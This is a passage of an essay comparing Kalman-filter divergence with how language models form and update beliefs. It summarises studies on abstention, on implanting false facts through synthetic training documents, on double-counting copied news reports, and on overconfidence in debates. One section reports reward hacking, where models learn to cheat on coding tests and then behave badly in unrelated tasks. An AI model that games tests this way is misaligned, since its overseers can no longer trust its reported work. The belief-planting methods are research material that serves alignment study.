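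Another part of the study avoids the problem by measuring GPT-4o's confidence before offering it the chance to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. GPT-4o's estimator was good and had some effect on what it did, but its controller used the estimate poorly. On similar questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had abstained on the 56.6 per cent of questions where it was least confident, roughly 94 per cent of its remaining answers would have been right (assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve). In fact 69.1 per cent were right, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer every question.

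Tests of stated probabilities give a more favourable picture of capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that in medical diagnosis, models' stated probabilities often leave out information that affects their decisions, but only slightly for the strongest models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models chose whether to accept contracts that paid for success and penalised failure, and their choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated.

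Written reasoning might connect the estimate to the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid toward a goal behind a locked door. They used probes to decode the model's estimate of its position, inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, and calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under that estimate. For positions the probes had not seen in training, this loss fell from 0.316 before the model reasoned to 0.199 afterwards. The probes' accuracy at finding the model's exact position also fell, from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent.

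Part of this improvement may be arithmetic, because when a belief is spread over positions that call for different moves, all the moves have similar expected values and even a carelessly chosen one loses little. The interventions are more informative. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action followed the new text, whereas editing its activations gave them little control. The model also saw the whole grid at every step, so it could reread its position and had little need to store it.

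### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can train a false fact into a model instead of altering its activations during a run, then see what else changes. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of introducing 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. They tried stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights that seemed to store the true version, and training the model on 40,000 generated documents written as though the fact were true.

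Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. After being given the false facts in a prompt or trained on the documents, the model reasoned from most of them, even in questions that never mentioned them. To test the false fact about baking cakes at a higher temperature, one question asked for a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. When a second model argued against a false fact over four turns, models that had it only from the prompt often gave it up, but models trained on the documents mostly kept it and argued back, though less reliably for the most absurd facts.

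The ordinary truth probe did not reveal this difference. It usually classified the false statement as true after both treatments, except when the statement was among the most absurd.

A model may have believed a claim even if it yields to an argument against it. A good Bayesian would give up a claim stated once in a prompt sooner than one supported by thousands of documents, because the single statement is weaker evidence. A model that kept its claim against every possible argument would do best on this test but fail Helton's condition that a believer must be able to respond to strong contrary evidence. Varying the strength of the argument and measuring how far confidence falls would be more informative. The evidence can also be mixed, as with the model trained on the inverse-cube law, which used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in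 a text.

The training documents described each false fact and its implications, so the models may have repeated some implications instead of working them out. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a method that largely rules this out. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, and then put a new fact in the tag. Although the model had seen no documents about the new fact, it acted on it as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. For most kinds of fact, it also reasoned about consequences nearly as often as models trained on that one fact. It abandoned the fact more easily when a user pushed back.

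The 86 per cent figure includes only answers that didn't mention the tag. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, but that isn't an obvious sign of disbelief. The activations are better evidence that the training changed more than how the model worded its answers. Sutradhar and Roger translated them into the words they pointed toward, and words like "false" and "wrong" came up far less often in the trained model than in the original.

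An implanted belief can pass tests of this kind and still have no effect where researchers expected one. Language models that learn to cheat on coding tests, known as reward hacking, often begin to behave badly in unrelated ways, but not if the prompt during training says that cheating is acceptable. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating when questioned, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse elsewhere than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

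Documents that linked cheating to something new, a habit of judging actions by their consequences, did carry over. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add an association but does not easily override an old one, at least with one model and far less text than the model first learned from. Whether the implanted belief was shallow depends on which uses we require of a belief. It guided what the model said about cheating, but not what the model learned from cheating. An engineer can check that the radar filter's posterior serves its two uses, feeding the next prediction and pointing the dish, but nobody has yet listed the uses that a language model's beliefs should serve.

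## Overconfident divergence in filters and in language models

An estimate that guides action does the most harm when it is badly wrong and its stated uncertainty is small. A filter can gradually reach this state through overconfident divergence. Its stated variance shrinks with each measurement, which also shrinks its gain, until new measurements have too little effect to correct a growing error. Ordinary overconfidence is milder, because an overconfident filter with a steady gain can keep following its target with errors that stay about the same size.

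### A filter that assumes nothing moves

Suppose a filter models a position as fixed, with no process noise and no prior information. Each measurement has a noise variance of 1, so under the filter's assumptions the best estimate is the average of all the measurements so far. The true position, however, starts at 0 and increases by 0.1 before each measurement. After 100 measurements the true position is 10, but the positions along the way average 5.05, so the estimate is about 4.95 too low. The filter computes a variance of 1/100 for this estimate, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

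| Measurements | Typical size of the error | Stated standard deviation | Weight of the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

After 100 measurements the NEES is about 2,450, when its expected value is 1. An engineer can notice this without knowing the true position. The filter predicts 5.05 for the next measurement, with a variance of 1.01, but the measurement will be near 10.1, so the NIS is about 25. By then nearly all the innovations have the same sign, so they also fail the whiteness test.

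Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, worked out how a filter's actual error develops when its equations or noise variances are wrong, and when that error stays bounded. Fitzgerald (1971), in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*, showed that the error can grow without limit, and that raising the process noise cures this only in some cases. It does in the present example, where a process noise of 0.1 makes the gain settle at 0.27 instead of falling towards zero. The estimate then lags about 0.27 behind the truth, well within its stated standard deviation of 0.52.

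### A robot that grows sure of its heading

A mapping robot's filter can diverge with much less warning. A robot exploring a building has to estimate its own position and heading together with the positions of landmarks, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping. In *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, Julier and Uhlmann (2001) simulated a robot that stands still and repeatedly measures the distance and bearing of one beacon. These readings locate the beacon relative to the robot but carry no information about which way the robot faces in the wider world. Yet the filter's heading variance fell to less than 6 per cent of its starting value, taking the stated standard deviation from 5 degrees to about 1.2. Julier and Uhlmann call the change "entirely spurious".

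An extended Kalman filter can become overconfident because it replaces each curved equation with a straight-line approximation at its latest estimate. Noise shifts that estimate, so successive approximations differ slightly. Suppose an instrument measures only the difference between two quantities, a − b. No number of readings can reveal b by itself. But if the filter treats half the readings as measurements of a − b and the other half as measurements of a − 1.02b, it has two equations and can solve for both unknowns. With a noise variance of 1, after 5,000 readings of each kind its stated variance for b would be 1, as though it had measured b directly once.

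Engineers call a quantity unobservable if no measurement depends on it. Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis (2007), in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, proved that a mapping robot has three such quantities, its global position along two axes and its heading, because shifting or rotating the robot and the whole map together changes no reading. The standard filter's approximate equations make heading appear observable, so the filter gains false information about it, which in turn reduces the stated uncertainty of everything else.

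Their later paper, *A First-Estimates Jacobian EKF for Improving SLAM Consistency*, tested a correction. The corrected filter computes its approximations from the first estimate of each landmark's position instead of the latest one, and makes a similar change for the robot's own position. Each approximation is less accurate, but the same quantities are unobservable in all of them. The table gives averages over 100 simulated runs. In each run, a robot made ten loops among 20 landmarks.

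| Filter | NEES for position and heading (expected value 3) | Heading error, in radians |
|---|---|---|
| Approximations at the true positions | 3.05 | 0.079 |
| Standard | 12.79 | 0.11 |
| Corrected | 3.68 | 0.082 |

The true positions are available only in a simulation, so the first row is an ideal. Huang and colleagues made the simulated sensors noisier than usual to bring out the effect. On real data from a car park in Sydney, the correction cut the position error from about 10 centimetres to about 5, but the NEES for position fell only from 2.89 to 2.52, against an expected 2.

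Adjusting the sensor noise doesn't remove this failure, because if the heading estimate changes for one finite value of R, it changes for all of them. The failure can also take a long time to appear. In a second simulation by Julier and Uhlmann, a moving robot's map looked sound for the first 3,000 steps and became visibly inconsistent before step 5,000, while most published experiments stopped after a few hundred. Bailey, Nieto and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency of the EKF-SLAM Algorithm*, found that engineers generally can't detect such a failure without ground truth. The innovations can look ordinary because the readings don't depend on the quantity the filter is falsely certain about. Julier and Uhlmann could recognise the failure because they knew in advance that the readings contained no information about heading.

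Researchers can test language models the same way, by giving a model text that carries no new information about a question and checking whether its confidence rises.

### Copies counted as confirmations

A filter adds precisions on the assumption that the errors in its measurements are independent. In the simplest case where this fails, the same estimate, with a variance of 4, arrives twice. The filter combines the two into an estimate with a variance of 2, though the second copy adds no information. Engineers can correct for this if they know how strongly the errors are correlated. For normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, k reports carry as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent reports.

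When the correlation between two estimates is unknown, engineers can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection, which weights the two precisions by ω and 1 − ω before adding them. Two copies of an estimate with a variance of 4 then have a combined precision of 0.25ω + 0.25(1 − ω) = 0.25, so the variance stays at 4. But when the two estimates are independent, the rule gives a larger combined variance than it should.

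*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models make such corrections. Each of its 2,976 problems had a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right with probability 0.65. The dependence between reports from the same source varied from none (they err separately) to complete (they are always the same). The prompt gave all the probabilities, so the exact posterior was known. The table gives the weight of three agreeing reports from one source, as a multiple of the weight of one independent report.

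| Dependence | Exact weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 |

Two open models also overcounted three fully dependent reports, which should count as one. Qwen2.5-32B counted them as 3.4 reports and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. Together, the three reports should raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.65, but at Gemma's weight they would raise it to about 0.97.

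Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made no such mistake. Of the 2,976 problems, Opus's answers were within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but two, and Sol's in all but one. Both reasoned before answering, whereas Haiku had its separate thinking mode switched off and the open models had none. Haiku could still write some working before its answer, and when it was instructed not to in a follow-up on 998 problems, its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. So the good results probably come from written calculation, as they did with the invented proteins, and they don't show how an internal credence would respond to copies. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol were exact less often: Opus in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the correct answer still depended on numbers the prompt no longer gave.

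Like covariance intersection, an instruction to count each source once reduces accuracy when the reports are independent. It cut Haiku's mean squared distance from the exact posterior from 0.031 to 0.001 when the reports were copies, but raised it from 0.014 to 0.043 when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their error with independent reports rose from almost zero to 0.044.

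News readers are rarely told how reports depend on one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by invented reports, and asked whether each claim was true.

| Share of 80 false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
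|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The two smaller models responded to copies much as they did to confirmations, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, and the rise from one copy to three was not statistically significant for either Gemini model.

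Double counting doesn't explain all of these results. A filter that counted every copy would be most confident after ten, but Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Part of phi4's drop may come from answers that ran past the length limit, which the researchers counted as not accepting the claim. Ten identical reports may also look suspicious. The names of the outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent.

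Engineers would normally deal with copies before they reach the filter. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a model that learns from a stream of news. They showed the judging model only one report from each detected group of copies, which reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of truths it accepted by at most 4.2 points. Their detector, which matched text, caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

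### A model's own output as evidence

The most dangerous copy to count as new evidence is a copy of the estimate itself. Suppose two tracking stations exchange estimates, and one receives its own estimate back and treats it as an independent measurement. The precision doubles, but the estimate doesn't change. After ten exchanges, a variance of 1 has fallen to about 0.001. Each innovation was exactly zero, so the estimates appeared to agree perfectly. The next real measurement, with a noise variance of 1, gets a weight of about 0.001.

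A language model's output becomes part of its input. With coin tosses, as mentioned earlier, models followed a count they had written even when it was wrong. Li and colleagues also told Qwen3-8B a coin's chance of heads and measured how much its prediction of the next toss changed with that number. The slope was only 0.10, where 1 would mean that the prediction followed the number fully. After the model had written out sixteen invented tosses, the slope was 0.93. The model responded to the invented tosses much as it might have responded to real ones. This helped because the tosses reflected the chance given in the prompt. If they had reflected a mistake, the model would have had sixteen new pieces of false evidence for it.

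The rise in confidence is easier to measure in debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides of six policy questions over three rounds. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should average about 50 per cent, whichever side the judge prefers.

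| 60 debates in each row | After the opening speech | After the final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A model against itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

In the last two rows the debaters are identical, so there is little reason for confidence to rise on average. A model could have predicted the rise, and the Martingale Score measures this kind of predictable drift.

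The timing of the estimates may explain the rise. Each time a model stated its chances, it had just written its latest speech but hadn't seen its opponent's, so it had one more speech in its own favour than against. A good reasoner would have allowed for the speech it couldn't see. Asking models to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise to about 3 points, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since any reminder to be modest might have had the same effect. The estimates might also express the confidence of the debater the model was playing rather than the model's own. Human college debaters put their own chances at about 65 per cent on average.

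Confidence and error both grew, and these are two of the three parts of divergence. Nobody tested for the third, which is whether the models became harder to sway as the debate went on. Adding one sentence removed most of the rise, which suggests that they may not have.

Outside debates, there is evidence that models give too little weight to their first opinions. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured the probabilities a model gave to various answers before and after it saw an answer proposed by a tool or a user. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested gave their earlier log-odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, where Bayes' rule gives them a weight of 1. A model that had favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 would thus treat the proposed answer as if those odds had been between 1.6 to 1 and 4.2 to 1. In filter terms, the gain was too high.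 On one set of logic problems, models adopted between 93 and 100 per cent of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

The same study found that errors could still reinforce themselves, because models adopted a wrong answer more readily when it was a mistake they were already inclined to make. Suppose a model tends to answer 137 when asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a tool also reports 137. The model should become more confident only if the tool's errors are independent of its own. If the tool is another copy of the same model, its agreement is much like the tracking station's returned estimate. Kawada and Kellis also found that a second piece of evidence added less than the first, so models discount repetition to some extent.

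### Questions the evidence cannot settle

For a language model, the equivalent of the robot's heading is a question that no text helps answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. The correct credence stays at 0.5 no matter how much astronomy someone reads.

A direct test would put more and more text about the galaxy into the prompt and apply a probe to many statements of this kind. The average readout would be a poor measure because it would stay at 0.5 if half the readouts drifted to 0.95 and half to 0.05, even though the stated variance p(1 − p) would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.0475. That would be spurious certainty like the robot's, and later measurements would be unlikely to correct it. The test would also need a control for the probe, since probes trained only on true and false statements are often confident about cities that don't exist.

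The tests with invented people come close to this case. Models accepted true and false claims about these people at nearly the same rates, so they could not tell them apart. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, phi4 chose it for 68 per cent of the false claims after one report, but for only 4 per cent after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 89 per cent to 41. A single report about a stranger is some evidence, unlike astronomy text, which is no evidence about whether the number of stars is odd or even. A model may therefore reasonably lean towards accepting the report. But the second and third copies added almost no evidence, and they still removed most of the "unsure" answers.

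### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Long conversations would be a natural place to look for divergence, because a filter's gain falls as its record grows. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a long task, and asked the question again. In some tasks, another model argued with them for up to ten rounds about moral dilemmas or safety. In others, the models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did their own research.

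| Share of stated answers that changed | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Grok 4, tested only on reading and research, changed 27.2 per cent of its answers after reading. Some answers might change anyway because models sample their output. But GPT-5 changed 1.7 per cent of its answers after research, which suggests that sampling accounts for little of its other changes on political questions.

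These are large movements, and a diverging filter would hardly have moved. Only one finding looks like divergence. Under persuasion, most changes in stated opinion came in the first few rounds, and later rounds added little. The models may have become less responsive to evidence, or the persuading model may have run out of new arguments. The models' choices of action, however, changed more as the conversations got longer.

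Another result is more like the robot's false information. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each political question from the reading material. Even without the 200 most relevant sentences in conservative texts, Grok 4's rate of change was 90 per cent, the same as with the full text. This rate is much higher than 27.2 per cent because the analysis used a small set of chosen topics. The model was evidently responding to something other than the passages about the question, perhaps the text's general outlook. A reader might reasonably infer something from an author's outlook, but hardly this much. DeepSeek-V3.1's changes were smaller and showed no clear pattern.

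The questions were moral and political, so they had no correct answers against which to measure error, and the study examined what models said and did, not their activations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines activations and reports that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, while facts unrelated to the conversation mostly keep their status. This too suggests that internal estimates remain easy to move. The paper also reports that adding the same direction to the activations can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, which complicates any search for divergence. A probe trained on short prompts may therefore be inaccurate by the fiftieth turn, and a readout that has stopped responding may reflect a change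 in how the model encodes its estimate.

### Whether the response to evidence falls

Of the three parts of divergence, a falling response to evidence has the least support in language models. The best sign of it is the declining slope of updates in long games, but the probe may account for part of that decline. Llama's behavior is evidence against it, because its predictions widened after the mean of its numbers switched, whereas a plain Kalman filter's variance would have kept shrinking.

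Li and colleagues make a more direct comparison by measuring how many new coin tosses a summary of earlier tosses is worth. A summary of 8 tosses should be worth 8 new ones, and a summary of 64 should be worth 64. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, either summary was worth a few dozen. These models therefore updated too little after 8 tosses and too much after 64, so their gain stayed roughly constant where a filter's would have fallen. Such a model could be badly overconfident early on, but more evidence wouldn't make it more resistant to updating.

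In the same experiments, when the prompt stated the coin's chance of heads as a report from a fairly reliable source, new tosses did not change the answers to one form of question. Answers to another form, with the same correct answer, reflected a weight of 54 tosses on the stated chance. A filter with zero variance would ignore new measurements however an engineer displayed its estimate. The model's resistance to new tosses depended on the form of the question, so it can't come from a single stored variance that governs every answer.

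The door and camera from the first example would make a better test. Suppose the prompt gives a probability of 0.05 that the door changes state between reports. The camera reports "open" ten times in a row, then "closed" repeatedly. A correct reasoner never becomes more than about 97.5 per cent sure that the door is open, because the door might have changed since the last report. Four "closed" reports are enough to bring its credence below one half, whether they follow ten "open" reports or twenty. A reasoner that ignored the possibility of change would need 16 "closed" reports after ten "open" ones and 32 after twenty.

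If a language model needed more new observations to change its estimate as the record grew longer, it would show the falling response to new data that defines a diverging filter. To study the model's internal estimate, researchers would have to use a probe to read its credence before it wrote out any calculation, and recheck the probe at each record length.
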